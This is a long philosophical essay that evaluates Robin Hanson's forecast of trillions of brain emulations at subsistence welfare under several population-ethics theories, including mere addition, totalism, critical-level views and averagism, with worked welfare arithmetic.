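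The size of the gap between the ems and the humans may also matter. Anders Herlitz defends a similar premise in a working paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen 2019). He imagines ten billion people in perfect health whose lives become even better, while another hundred billion people come to exist who are just as happy but catch the flu one winter. Herlitz thinks it would be "ludicrous" to deny that this is an improvement. But his added people live almost as well as the original ones, whereas the ems are 59 points worse off than the humans. Arrhenius reports that Parfit, in personal communication, had doubts about the Mere Addition Principle when the added people are much worse off than everyone else. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, considers the more general view that adding lives that are good in themselves may make the world as a whole worse.

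People with such doubts are unlikely to be persuaded by a tiny gain to the humans, but under Huemer's principle the mixed world would be better even if each human gained only a thousandth of a point. Someone who thinks adding 10 trillion lives at 1 makes the strict version worse would want to know whether the humans' gain is large enough to make up for it, and ten points each might or might not be enough.

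### Pareto Plus

The strict version of the example, with the humans at 50 in both worlds, is still a mere addition. Some philosophers think even this would be an improvement. In the same collection, Melinda Roberts calls their principle Pareto Plus. It holds that merely adding a person whose life is worth having makes things better, other things being equal.

Huemer argues for this conclusion as follows. Suppose an em could live at welfare ½, at welfare 1, or not at all. Living at ½ is at least as good as not existing, and living at 1 is better than living at ½. So it is better for there to be an em at 1 than for there to be no em. Repeating this step 10 trillion times implies that the mixed world is better than the human-only world, even though no human gains anything.

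Roberts thinks Pareto Plus is dangerous. If adding a person at welfare 10 makes the world better when nobody else is made worse off, it is hard to deny that it still does when one existing person falls from 10 to 9. We might then have to ask people to make sacrifices just so that more people will exist. She worries that audiences who hear this will refuse to do anything about climate change. That would be a reason to hope the principle is false, but she also answers the arguments for it.

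One of them comes from Peter Singer. If it is bad to create a miserable child, it seems that it should be good to create a happy one. Roberts accepts that a happy child who never exists has missed out on something, but in her view a loss counts morally only in a world where the person who suffers it exists at some time. The miserable child's loss counts because she exists and would have been better off not existing. The happy child's loss does not count because she never exists in the world where she misses out. Likewise, the ems' absence from the human-only world does not count against that world.

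Roberts's view also blocks Huemer's short argument. She considers a case from John Broome in which Jamie could be absent, live at 5, or live at 10, and everyone else lives at 5 in all three worlds. The world with Jamie at 10 is better than the one with Jamie at 5, and Roberts holds that it is exactly as good as the one without him. So adding Jamie at 5 makes things worse, although his life is worth living and nobody else is affected. In the same way, she would say that an em at ½ is worse than no em at all if the em could have lived at 1.

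On the strict version, the ranking of two worlds depends on whether a third is available. If the only options are no ems and ems at 1, Roberts would call the two worlds equally good. But suppose a small change to the software would let the ems live at 5 without making the humans worse off. Then each em at 1 has lost 4 points in a world where it exists, and the world with ems at 1 becomes worse than the human-only world. Roberts answers that these are not the same two worlds in both cases, because the alternatives open to people are part of what a possible future is. This avoids a contradiction, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that a given set of lives is equally good whatever else could have happened.

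Suppose engineers could fill the cities with either copies of Ann, who would each live at 1, or copies of Bob, who would each live at 5. Roberts also accepts that these outcomes are equally good, because Ann's copies could not have lived any better, since their only alternative was not to exist. Parfit and many others reject this conclusion.

Even if she is right, her argument does not count against the main version of the example. The humans exist in the human-only world, where they live at 50 and could have lived at 60, so their loss counts there. Rejecting Pareto Plus does not require rejecting Dominance Addition.

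### Where the ems differ from Parfit's newcomers

In Parfit's A+, we can imagine the Americas empty and leave everyone else's lives as they were. We cannot remove the ems in the same way, because the humans' ten extra points come from the ems' labor. So when humans in the mixed world ask whether it would have been better if the ems had never existed, they have a selfish reason to answer no, which makes them poor judges of the case. Their dependence on the ems does not block Huemer's principle, which applies regardless of why the original people gain.

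Ems also affect one another. In Hanson's account, an em considering making a copy would like the company but dislike the competition for work. Adding the ems one at a time would therefore not be a series of mere additions, because the later ems would make the earlier ones worse off. Comparing the human-only world with the world containing all the ems doesn't show this loss, because no em exists in the human-only world and so none can be made worse off by the change.

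The newcomers in A+ are also strangers to everyone in the original group, whereas each em begins as a copy of a particular human. Hanson wrote that people would need richer concepts of identity to deal with copies made at many different times. Suppose engineers scan 100 humans and make 100 billion ems from each. The example treats these ems as new people who start with someone else's memories. But if a person survives as her copies, the ems' lives are not additions. Ann, one of the humans scanned, would have had one life at welfare level 50 and now has 100 billion lives at level 1.

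It is hard to say whether this would be good for Ann. Hanson argues that people who agree to it evidently prefer many poorer copies to one richer copy, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. His comparison works best if the copies are other people, as children are. If they are Ann herself, she has accepted a life at welfare level 1 in every branch in exchange for a great many branches. Whether the copies are the same people as the originals matters to anyone who counts only people who would exist anyway, because if they are, all the ems' welfare belongs to 100 such people.

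Copying might also reduce the value the ems add. Chappell explores the value of diversity as another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If variety among lives is valuable in itself, 10 trillion lives copied from 100 people would add less value than 10 trillion unrelated lives. The copies would diverge, and Hanson expects an em in a family of a million to try hard to be different, but they would all start from the same 100 personalities.

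The forecast differs most seriously from a mere addition in how it affects humans who own nothing. Dominance Addition and Benign Addition both require that *everyone* in the original population gains. If even one human loses, the Modal Pareto Principle no longer applies, because that human would prefer the human-only world. Many people have little besides their ability to work, so under the forecast everyone gains only if someone compensates these people for lost wages.

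Hanson thought compensation was possible because the total wealth of the world would rise. He suggested that politicians tax uploads and copies and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly with the tax, but still faster than in a world without uploads. He added that politicians would have to identify the losers, and that political systems have often failed to find such deals. If they fail again, some people will be worse off even though everyone could have gained.

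### What would happen without the ems?

In the example, humans stay at 50 if there are no ems. But in 1994 Hanson expected wealth per person to rise even without uploads, because he thought economic growth would soon outpace the rate at which humans can have babies, at least until someone built artificial wombs or until resources and new knowledge ran short. If humans would reach 70 on their own, then every human is 10 points worse off in the mixed world, and adding the ems is neither a mere addition nor a benign one.

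How likely humans are to do as well without the ems depends on which humans we consider. Hanson's growth model raises human income 80-fold in ten years. At the growth rates he assumes for an economy without machine workers, the same rise would take about 160 years, so people alive when the ems arrive would have little chance of doing as well without them. Their distant descendants might be equally well off in either world, particularly if extra wealth adds little to the welfare of people who are already very rich. For those descendants, the comparison would then be the strict version of mere addition, in which the ems exist and no human is better or worse off.

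But the distant descendants would not be the same people in both worlds. In Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen's collection, Tim Campbell discusses Wilma, who can conceive now or wait two months. If she waits, a different sperm and egg will join, and she will have a different child. A change as large as the arrival of the ems would affect when almost everyone has children and with whom, so within a few generations the two worlds would have no humans in common. The example's "same 10 billion humans" are realistic only if they were already alive when the two futures diverged.

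Humanity might also die out sooner in one world than in the other. Suppose that humans without ems would soon go extinct, after 10 billion more lives, while with ems another 30 billion humans would live at 60. These humans would be additions too, and the mixed world would still be a benign addition. Suppose instead that humans alone would have 100 billion lives at 50, but that ems exterminate them after 10 billion. Hanson put this kind of risk at no more than 30% in the first year. In this case the ems would have replaced 90 billion humans, which would not be an addition in any sense, even if the 10 billion had lived at 60.

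Most people would regard the loss of those 90 billion lives as terrible, and Huemer builds an argument on this reaction. He observes that most of us think it better for humanity to survive longer, and that we would care just as much about avoiding a nuclear war if anthropologists discovered that our species was older than they had thought. If extra lives later in time make the world better, he argues, so should extra lives elsewhere in space. On this argument, someone who mourns the missing generations, as Caplan might, has accepted something close to Pareto Plus and needs a reason to exclude the ems. They could say that the missing humans would have lived at 50 and the ems live only at 1. Or they could say that extinction is bad for another reason, such as ending projects that people have carried on for thousands of years.

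### If only people who would exist anyway count

Many people think morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. On one version of this idea, we compare two worlds by looking only at those who exist in both, which here means the 10 billion humans and not the ems.

When every human goes from 50 to 60, the humans gain 100 billion points in total, so the mixed world is better. This verdict doesn't depend on the ems' welfare and would be the same if they were miserable. Huemer raises this objection to Narveson's view that a world can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Narveson's view seems to imply that creating ten billion people who live in constant agony would be an improvement if it made existing people slightly happier.

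To avoid this, many who leave out good extra lives still count bad ones. The verdict on the forecast then depends heavily on how the worst-off ems live. The humans' gain of 100 billion points equals the suffering of 10 billion ems at −10, or one em in a thousand. If the good lives of the other ems cannot offset that suffering, the human-only world comes out better once more than that share of ems live so badly.

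Now suppose that a tenth of the humans have no capital and fall from 50 to 10, while the rest rise to 60. The 9 billion winners gain 90 billion points, and the 1 billion losers lose 40 billion. Someone who adds up gains and losses still prefers the mixed world, by 50 billion points. The losses would exceed the gains if more than a fifth of humans fell to 10, which is a real possibility given how many people own almost nothing.

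| Case | Humans in the human-only world | Humans in the mixed world | Sum of gains and losses | Better world if we add up gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 10 billion at 50 | 10 billion at 50 | 0 | Neither |
| Every human gains | 10 billion at 50 | 10 billion at 60 | +100 billion | Mixed |
| A tenth lose | 10 billion at 50 | 9 billion at 60, 1 billion at 10 | +50 billion | Mixed |
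| Humans would have grown richer alone | 10 billion at 70 | 10 billion at 60 | −100 billion | Human-only |

There are other ways to treat the case where a tenth lose than simply adding up gains and losses. The human-only world is better if a point lost counts for more than 2.25 points gained. Someone who wants to minimise the largest individual loss would also choose the human-only world, because nobody there misses out on more than 10 points, whereas the losers in the mixed world each give up 40. Under Roberts's principle, one world can be worse than another only if someone who exists in it could have been better off. That is true of both worlds, so the principle does not settle the matter.

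In theory, the losers could easily be compensated. If welfare could pass from person to person one for one, the humans could share their gains and all live at 55. Alternatively, a tax of 0.004 points on each em would bring the losers back to 50. Either way, the verdict would no longer depend on how we weigh losses against gains. If every human ended up even slightly above 50, Dominance Addition would apply again.

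Huemer thinks that ignoring people who do not yet exist is a bias. He imagines a couple, Jon and Mary, considering a third child who would have a good life but make them slightly worse off. A friend who advises against it seems reasonable. Twenty years later, the same friend tells the family at dinner that it would have been better if Sally, the third child, had never been born. This seems outrageous, although everything has happened as the friend expected. Huemer concludes that the friend was wrong both times. Someone who counts only people who exist in both worlds can reply that their verdict never changes, since Sally exists in only one of them. But they would have to stand by the remark at dinner, and the humans would have to be willing to say something similar to the ems if the ems had made them at all worse off.

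A compromise is to count people who exist in only one world, but give their welfare less weight. Because there are 10 trillion ems, even a very small weight matters. In the case where a tenth of humans lose, if each point lost counts three times as much as a point gained, the humans' losses outweigh their gains by 30 billion points. If an em's welfare counts for more than 0.3% of a human's, the ems' welfare more than offsets this loss and the mixed world is better.

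## Would a totalist prefer the mixed world?

A totalist gives an em's welfare the same weight as a human's. In the human-only world, 10 billion people at 50 have 500 billion points of welfare. In the mixed world, the humans have 600 billion points and the ems have 10 trillion, for a total of 10.6 trillion. A totalist therefore prefers the mixed world, whose total is about 21 times as large. The humans' gain barely affects this result, since the total would still be 10.5 trillion if they stayed at 50.

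### How good do the ems' lives have to be?

Suppose the ems' arrival changes the humans' total welfare by G, and there are E ems with an average welfare of w. The mixed world has the larger total when G + E × w is above zero, so the break-even level is

w = −G / E

In the example, G is 100 billion and E is 10 trillion, so the two worlds tie when the average em's welfare is −0.01. Nobody could tell a life at that level from a neutral one, so the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the average em's welfare is positive or negative.

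Changing the assumptions about humans hardly moves the break-even level, because there are a thousand ems for every human:

| Case | Change in the humans' total welfare | Break-even em welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Every human goes from 50 to 60 | +100 billion | −0.01 |
| Humans stay at 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of humans fall to 10, the rest rise to 60 | +50 billion | −0.005 |
| Humans would have reached 70 alone | −100 billion | +0.01 |
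| Humans alone would have had 100 billion lives at 50, but ems exterminate them after 10 billion lives at 60 | −4.4 trillion | +0.44 |

Even in the last case, ems at welfare 1 have good enough lives for a totalist to prefer the mixed world.

Some people will see this as a reason to reject totalism. Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", creatures who gain so much from each sacrifice that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone else to them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses digital minds that could be such monsters and reports Parfit's point that a large enough population has much the same effect as one enormously happy creature. The ems are such a population. With 10 trillion of them at 1, a totalist would prefer the mixed world even if every human in it lived at −900. In the forecast, humans gain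 from the ems and make no such sacrifice. But a totalist who accepts the sum has no objection in principle to a version in which humans suffer terribly.

Uncertainty about the ems' lives matters much more than uncertainty about the humans'. Huemer thought we could easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2. Suppose a forecaster considers every level between those two equally likely for the average em. The expected gain from the mixed world is then 5.1 trillion points, but it has a one in three chance of being the worse world, possibly by almost 10 trillion.

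### If some of the ems are miserable

The mixed world can have the larger total even if many ems are miserable. Suppose a share s of the ems live at −10 and the rest at 1. Their average welfare is then 1 − 11s, which reaches the break-even level of −0.01 when s is about 9.2%. The mixed world therefore has the larger total as long as fewer than about 920 billion ems are miserable. If the miserable ems live at −100, the limit falls to 1%, or 100 billion.

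A million copies held by pirates would have no visible effect on these sums, but a mistake about a whole family of copies would matter more. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. If these "clans" were equal in size, each would have 10 billion members, and about 92 miserable clans would be enough to make a totalist prefer the human-only world. Members of a clan have the same temperament and often do similar work, so whatever makes one miserable could easily affect the others too.

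Simon Knutsson (2024) rejects this kind of offsetting, arguing that one person's happiness can never make up for another's misery. He favors a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and considers other things only to break ties. If nobody in the human-only world is miserable, then on this theory a single tortured em makes the mixed world worse, whatever happens to everyone else. If some humans would be miserable without the ems, the mixed world could still be better, provided the ems' wealth relieved more misery than their arrival caused.

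Knutsson also believes the best possible population is zero, which would make the human-only world worse than no world at all if anyone in it suffered. Most people reject that conclusion, and many would reject the ranking by misery for implying it. Knutsson accepts the conclusion, and he thinks disagreements in population ethics come mostly from different basic judgments. That seems right here, since adding up welfare would not persuade someone who denies that a trillion good lives can outweigh one terrible one.

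### Hanson's own evaluation

Near the end of *The Age of Em*, in the chapter *Choices*, Hanson asks whether the em world is good. He begins with people who don't care about the distant future, for whom the em era is worth zero however it turns out. Others care mainly about the very distant future, which he calls beyond the scope of the book. For everyone else, he starts with the criteria that people actually use. Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to evaluate possible futures for 2050 and found that they cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly future people would be, and very little about population, pleasure, wealth, poverty or freedom. Hanson suspects that when people think abstractly about the far future, they are partly showing others that they respect moral norms.

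On the book's website, Hanson says the em world does well on warmth and morality, and also on "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living", because productive people are happier.

This criterion is not quite the totalist's, because it counts the lives that people find worth living and ignores how good those lives are. The mixed world has 10.01 trillion such lives and the human-only world has 10 billion, and the count would be the same if every em lived at 50. The criterion also relies on the ems' own opinion of their lives. Hanson expects that opinion to be favorable, writing that most ems remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, love their jobs and think it good to be an em. But lenders and employers would select for this attitude, and that selection weakens it as evidence, just as it weakened the contract lawyer's consent.

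The link between productivity and happiness may not carry over to ems either. The most productive people today have money, admiration and some control over their working day, and these may account for much of their happiness. Ems would have their temperaments but earn barely enough to exist. Hanson points out that most ems would be equally poor, so they would not feel the shame of being poorer than their neighbors.

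Ems' memories could also make their lives seem better than they are. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a scheme, based on Hanson's ideas, in which one em takes a vacation every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation and works cheerfully. But a totalist has to count the experiences that occur, so each day of vacation counts once, however many copies remember it, alongside a thousand days of work. If the vacation is worth 10 points and each working day is worth −0.02, the total is −10, although all thousand copies would sincerely report a wonderful life.

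Hanson gave a critic of his forecast another argument. Most humans who ever lived, and nearly all animals, lived at subsistence, so anyone who thinks such lives are not worth living seems committed to the view that most of our ancestors should never have existed. The critic replied that he would have wanted their lives to be better, not more numerous. This doesn't address whether their lives were worth living, which is the question that matters to a totalist. In his Econlib review, Caplan complained that Hanson's comparison makes the forecast sound worse. He wrote that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child will earn a subsistence wage like almost every animal that ever lived.

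Someone else in the discussion between Hanson and his critic was unsure whether she found her own life worth living. She had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. But she said that if anyone proposed creating another person to live the same 56 years, she would ask why on earth they would want to. Her answer shows why an em's wish to keep running is poor evidence that its whole life is above zero. People can have good reasons to continue a life they would not have chosen to start, and they may simply fear death.

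Caplan thought employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that most of Hanson's details were therefore wrong. Hanson replied (also in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*) that most of his forecasts don't depend on how robot-like the ems are. For example, copying would still push wages down, and traffic would still limit the size of cities. Hanson is probably right about the economics, but the totalist sum depends on personality. A person with no interests outside work might find an em's life delightful, or might enjoy so little of it that their welfare would be barely above zero.

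### What Hanson's scores measure

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked for scores out of 10 on a scale from hell to paradise, and his first question was about Earth as it currently exists. He also asked about an em era that ended in human extinction, which suggested to Hanson that Caplan wanted the total value of the entire future. Hanson therefore took the first question to be about a future in which neither ems nor any other AI ever appears. He also changed the scale to run from the worst case to the best, because he could not tell how many people would be suffering in hell or for how long.

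Hanson's score of 5 could come entirely from civilization's chance of surviving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future in which civilization dies out early is worth 2 and a long, flourishing one is worth 8. If reaching the em era gives an even chance of each, it scores 5 without counting any value in the ems' own lives. Hanson does value their lives, as he said when he welcomed trillions of them, but we can't infer how much from his score.

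Only the differences between his scores are meaningful, because zero on his scale is the worst case, which might be a universe full of misery rather than an empty one. So a 5 doesn't mean that the em future is two and a half times as good as a 2. Reaching the em era adds 3 points, and the extinction of biological humans a year later subtracts 0.1, a thirtieth as much. In the totalist sums, the mixed world beats the human-only world by 10.1 trillion points, and without its humans it would lose 600 billion, about a seventeenth as much. So a totalist who cares about humans and ems equally would also consider human extinction a small loss, because there are so few humans.

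In his post on Econlib (2016), Caplan was appalled by that trade-off. He wrote that Hanson would surely be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows, and couldn't understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile this horror with his optimism about the distant future. Since Hanson also called the lost 0.1 a huge harm, he and Caplan may agree that extinction would be a catastrophe in absolute terms, but they disagree about whether anything could make up for it.

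A totalist thinks enough em welfare could make up for the loss of humans. Without any humans, the ems would match the 500 billion points of the human-only world at a welfare of just 0.05 each, and at a welfare of 1, 500 billion ems would be enough. Caplan says that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate the disaster. He may think that ems have no experiences, in which case a totalist would agree with him, because their total welfare would be zero. Or he may think that the survival of biological humans matters in a way that no amount of welfare can outweigh. That view is incompatible with totalism, and it could be right even if every em is conscious.

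A commenter called Jared proposed a case in which everyone wakes up tomorrow as software, mentally the same in every way, with robot bodies available at almost no cost. Biological humanity has died out, but everyone we know is still there. People who would not object must care mainly about minds, and people who would be horrified must either care about the biological species or doubt that the software is conscious. Another commenter, Peter Gerdes, doubted that extinction would be permanent in any case. He thought that scanning a brain is much harder than assembling a human genome and synthetic egg cells, so ems could bring biological humans back whenever they wanted.

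### Doubts that ems are conscious

In his introduction, Hanson lists "is it conscious?" among the questions that other writers ask about ems, and says he will look at the social consequences instead. But he then writes that ems think and feel like humans and can be happy or sad, proud or ashamed. Caplan thinks Hanson is taking a side while pretending not to. In an assessment on Econlib, Caplan argued that an agnostic would have spent about half the book on the lives of biological humans, and estimated that Hanson spent about 2% on them.

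The definition of an em does not settle whether ems are conscious, because it covers only signals and behavior. An em will insist that it is conscious if the original human would, whether or not it has any experiences. Gerdes argued that replacing brain cells with chips that do the same job should be no different from replacing arms and legs with better artificial ones, which nobody minds. But he counted generating experiences as part of the job, and Caplan doubts that chips would do that. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, even if the program behaves exactly like one.

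Tom West raised a different doubt in a comment on Caplan's review. He agreed that minds are physical, but thought that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would understand it well enough to keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson answered that we don't know of any part of the brain that could be cut out to remove self-awareness while leaving the rest working. West replied that we are also nowhere near emulating a brain. If West is right that self-awareness could be removed, an employer worried that its workers might rebel would have a reason to remove it.

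Scott Alexander has a similar worry about smaller changes. Hanson expects engineers to make minor "tweaks" to em minds, and Alexander lists some that employers would like, such as simulated stimulants without side effects and direct control over the brain's reward centers. Workers might then be unable to think about anything but their task. Alexander is not sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious. If they are, and the employer keeps their reward centers switched on, they might feel intense pleasure all the time. A totalist who thinks welfare consists of pleasure would have to put their welfare far above 1, while one who thinks a good life also needs friendship or freedom might put it at zero or lower.

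Alexander concedes that it is hard to argue on utilitarian grounds against a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. He objects that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He admits that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but says he would defend them anyway. Since he objects to letting totalism decide, a correct calculation of total welfare does not answer him.

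If ems have no experiences, their 10 trillion points disappear, but the humans still have 600 billion instead of 500 billion, so a totalist still prefers the mixed world. Caplan reaches the same verdict without using totalism. He calls Hanson's scenario "very bright" because biological humans would be immensely prosperous, and he hopes it comes about, though he thinks it astronomically unlikely.

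The question is harder for a totalist who is unsure whether ems are conscious. Let p be the probability that they are, and w their average welfare if they are. The mixed world has the larger expected total when p × w is above −0.01. If conscious ems would have a welfare of 1, any value of p is enough, and a 1% chance that they are conscious adds as much expected welfare as the humans' entire gain. But Caplan thinks that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish." If that means −10, the mixed world has the larger expected total only if p is below one in a thousand. For someone who is 99% sure that ems are not conscious, the expected loss from their suffering would be ten times the humans' gain. Caplan doesn't make this calculation, and nothing he writes commits him to it. But a totalist who shared both of his opinions about ems would need to be extraordinarily confident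 that they are not conscious before hoping for the em era.

### Critical levels

Some philosophers and economists who like the totalist's method of adding up lives dislike where it puts the zero. They subtract a fixed critical level, c, from each person's welfare before adding:

value of a population = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels of the n people. An added life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. A life between zero and c is good for the person who lives it, but adding it makes the world worse.

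In the example, the humans' gain is still worth 100 billion, and the ems now contribute 10 trillion × (1 − c), so the two worlds tie when c is 1.01. At a critical level of 1, the mixed world is worth 590 billion and the human-only world 490 billion. At a critical level of 2, the mixed world is worth −9.42 trillion and the human-only world 480 billion. Raising the critical level by one point thus turns a modest advantage for the mixed world into an enormous disadvantage, so a critical-level theorist has to know the critical level very precisely. If the critical level is 2, raising the ems' welfare from 1 to 2.1 would make the mixed world better again.

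The best-known defenders of critical levels are the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) adapts an example from Parfit in which a parent has a handicapped child. The parent can spend resources to raise this child's welfare from 0 to 5, or can have a second child who would live at 6 while the first stays at 0. The parent lives at 6 either way. Total welfare is 11 with one child and 12 with two, so a totalist would have the second child and leave the first without help. Many people think this is wrong. Subtracting a critical level c from the welfare of each life gives 11 − 2c for helping the first child and 12 − 3c for having a second, so any critical level above 1 reverses the totalist's verdict.

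Their main argument concerns people whom a choice does not affect. They imagine settlers who have lost all contact with Earth and must make an important decision. It seems the settlers should be able to work out which option is best without knowing how many people live on Earth or how well they live. The economists call this requirement existence independence. If it holds, the welfare level at which an added life makes a population neither better nor worse must be the same for every population. Totalists set that level at zero and so reach the repugnant conclusion. Avoiding that conclusion requires a positive level. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) had already derived critical-level principles from a similar axiom, that the welfare of the dead should not affect how we rank futures.

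They also deny that anyone gains by coming into existence. Someone who does not exist has no interests, so an em at 1 cannot be better off than if it had never existed. This conflicts with Huemer's claim that the ems would prefer the mixed world, and it leaves open a positive critical level. If existing benefited the em, it would be hard to explain why creating it, without making anyone worse off, should make the world worse.

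In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome, who devised the case of Jamie, offers another reason to accept a single level. Many people feel that adding someone is neutral over a wide range of welfare, so that adding Jamie at either 5 or 10 is neither good nor bad. If "neutral" means that the world with him is exactly as good as the world without him, then the world with Jamie at 5 is as good as the world with Jamie at 10, which is false because he is better off at 10. So at most one level can be neutral in this sense. Broome thinks the location of that level is vague, which is a serious difficulty when the ranking changes between 1 and 1.02.

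Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, raises the main objection to critical-level views, which he calls the Sadistic Conclusion: adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. At a critical level of 2, each em at 1 counts as −1, so adding 10 trillion of them lowers the total by 10 trillion. Adding 50 billion people in agony at −100 lowers it by only 5.1 trillion. Given that choice, a critical-level theorist would have to say that it is better to create the 50 billion victims than the ems, even though every em would be glad to be alive. The theorist would also have to rank a world containing only 10 billion tortured people above one containing only 10 trillion ems.

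Blackorby and his colleagues know about this result and still defend positive critical levels. They prove that no principle meeting their basic conditions can satisfy independence, never favor creating people with bad lives for their own sake, and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. They choose to keep independence, but they also describe "restricted" principles that avoid both conclusions. Under those principles, the settlers would have to learn about Earth before deciding.

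Ems create a further problem for critical levels, because they make it unclear what counts as one life. Suppose an em's life is worth 1 and consists of a hundred short-lived copies, each worth 0.01. A totalist values this at 1 whether it is one life or a hundred. With a critical level of 0.5, one life contributes 0.5, while a hundred separate lives contribute −49. The critical level is subtracted once for each new person, so a theorist has to decide whether an em that splits off a copy for an hour has created a new person. With 10 trillion ems, counting each copy as a separate life changes the value of the mixed world from 5.6 trillion to about −489 trillion, although everyone's experiences are the same.

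One response to the difficulty of choosing a critical level is to use a range of them. Roughly, one world is then better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range, so some pairs of worlds have no ranking. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study theories of this kind in *The structure of critical sets*. Such theories also respect the intuition that there is a range of welfare levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Thornley notes that a single critical level cannot accommodate this intuition.

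If the range of critical levels runs from 0 to 5, the mixed world is better at the bottom of the range and worse at the top, so neither world is better than the other. Each human gains 10 points, but would have to gain 4,000 for the mixed world to be better at every level. It seems odd that adding people whose existence is supposed to be neutral could cancel such large benefits to everyone else. More recently, *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) proposed that one world is better than another only if it is ahead by a margin, which can depend on the difference in population size. With a critical level of zero and a margin of 2 points for each extra person, the mixed world would need an advantage of 20 trillion points. Its advantage is 10.1 trillion, so the two worlds would again be unranked.

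## Would an averagist prefer the human-only world?

An averagist ranks the two worlds by average welfare. The average is 50 in the human-only world and about 1.06 in the mixed world, where 10.01 trillion people have a total of 10.6 trillion points of welfare. An averagist therefore prefers the human-only world, even though every human is better off in the mixed world and every em has a life worth living. So averagists have to reject Dominance Addition.

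The economist John Harsanyi defended averagism, and his best-known argument makes this verdict look sensible. In it, you choose between the two worlds without knowing who you would be, with an equal chance of being anyone in the world you choose. You are certain to have a welfare of 50 in the human-only world, while in the mixed world you have a 99.9% chance of being an em with a welfare of 1. Almost anyone would pick the human-only world.

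But this choice assumes that you will exist whichever world you pick, and 99.9% of the people in the mixed world would not exist in the human-only one. Suppose instead that you have an equal chance of being any of the 10.01 trillion people who might exist, and that never existing is worth 0 to you. The human-only world then gives you one chance in a thousand of a life at 50, for an average of 0.05, while the mixed world still averages 1.06. So whether the argument supports averagism depends on whether never existing counts as a bad result. Blackorby and his colleagues would object to assigning it a value of 0, since they deny that someone who never exists has any level of welfare.

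### How many ems an averagist would accept

The humans gain 100 billion points in total, and each em is 49 points below the average of the human-only world. The mixed world has the higher average as long as there are fewer than about 2 billion ems (100 billion ÷ 49), or one for every five humans. With 2 billion ems, the average would be 50.2. In the strict version, where the humans gain nothing, adding even one em at 1 lowers the average, so an averagist would prefer the human-only world.

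If there are 10 trillion ems, they would need an average welfare of 49.99 for the two worlds to tie. For a totalist, the break-even level was −0.01. The worlds would also tie if each human instead had a welfare of 49,050.

Each additional em lowers the average by less than the one before. The average is 30.5 with 10 billion ems, 6.4 with 100 billion, 1.6 with a trillion and 1.06 with 10 trillion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization that settled the stars could support at least 10⁵² simulated lives. If those were ems at welfare 1, the average would fall only from 1.06 to 1. An averagist who has accepted the first trillion ems therefore has little reason to object to the rest.

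To an averagist, losing the humans would matter just as little. If they all disappeared from the mixed world, the average would again fall from 1.06 to 1. Caplan thought that no number of ems could make up for human extinction. He can use averagism to argue against creating the ems, but not to explain why the humans' extinction afterwards would be a catastrophe.

Doubts about whether ems are conscious make the em era look better to an averagist, but worse to a totalist who expects conscious ems to live at 1. If ems have no experiences, an averagist leaves them out, and the mixed world has an average of 60. If p is the probability that they are conscious, the expected average is 60 − 58.9p, which is above 50 when p is less than about 17%. So an averagist who shares Caplan's doubts about software minds may welcome the em era.

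### Everyone who has ever lived

These averages leave out everyone who died before the ems arrived. The welfare of the dead adds the same amount to both worlds, so it doesn't affect a totalist's comparison. It can affect the comparison for an averagist who counts all lives, because the dead make up a much larger share of the human-only world than of the mixed world.

Suppose 100 billion humans lived in the past, at an average welfare of 10. The average over everyone who ever lives is 13.6 in the human-only world and 1.15 in the mixed world. The human-only world has the higher average unless past humans' average welfare was below about −3.9, which would mean that past lives were, on average, not worth living.

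Counting animals changes the result because so many have lived. Suppose there were 10 trillion past lives at welfare 0. The human-only world now has an average of 0.05, because 500 billion points are shared among 10.01 trillion lives. The mixed world has 10.6 trillion points and 20.01 trillion lives, for an average of 0.53. The averagist now prefers the mixed world, although nothing about the humans or the ems has changed.

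Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result of this kind. They call the lives that exist whatever we choose the background population. If Z is the number of background lives, c their average welfare, and u₁ to uₙ the welfare levels of the people whose existence or welfare depends on the choice, then

average = c + [(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)] / (Z + n)

The bracketed part is a critical-level sum with critical level c. When the background is very large, dividing by Z + n affects both worlds almost equally, so the world with the larger bracketed sum has the higher average. An averagist then ranks the worlds as a critical-level theorist would, which is also how a totalist would rank them if c is 0.

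In the example with c at 0, the bracket is 21.2 times as large for the mixed world as for the human-only world. Without a background, the mixed world also has 1,001 times as many people to divide by, which more than cancels this advantage. Adding the same past lives to both worlds lowers that ratio, and the mixed world has the higher average once it has fewer than 21.2 times as many lives as the human-only world. This takes about 485 billion past lives, the same number that Tarsney and Thomas's formula for the necessary size gives. More ems would hardly raise that number. However many ems there are at welfare 1, the mixed world's average without a background cannot fall below 1, and 490 billion past lives at 0 are enough to make the mixed world better.

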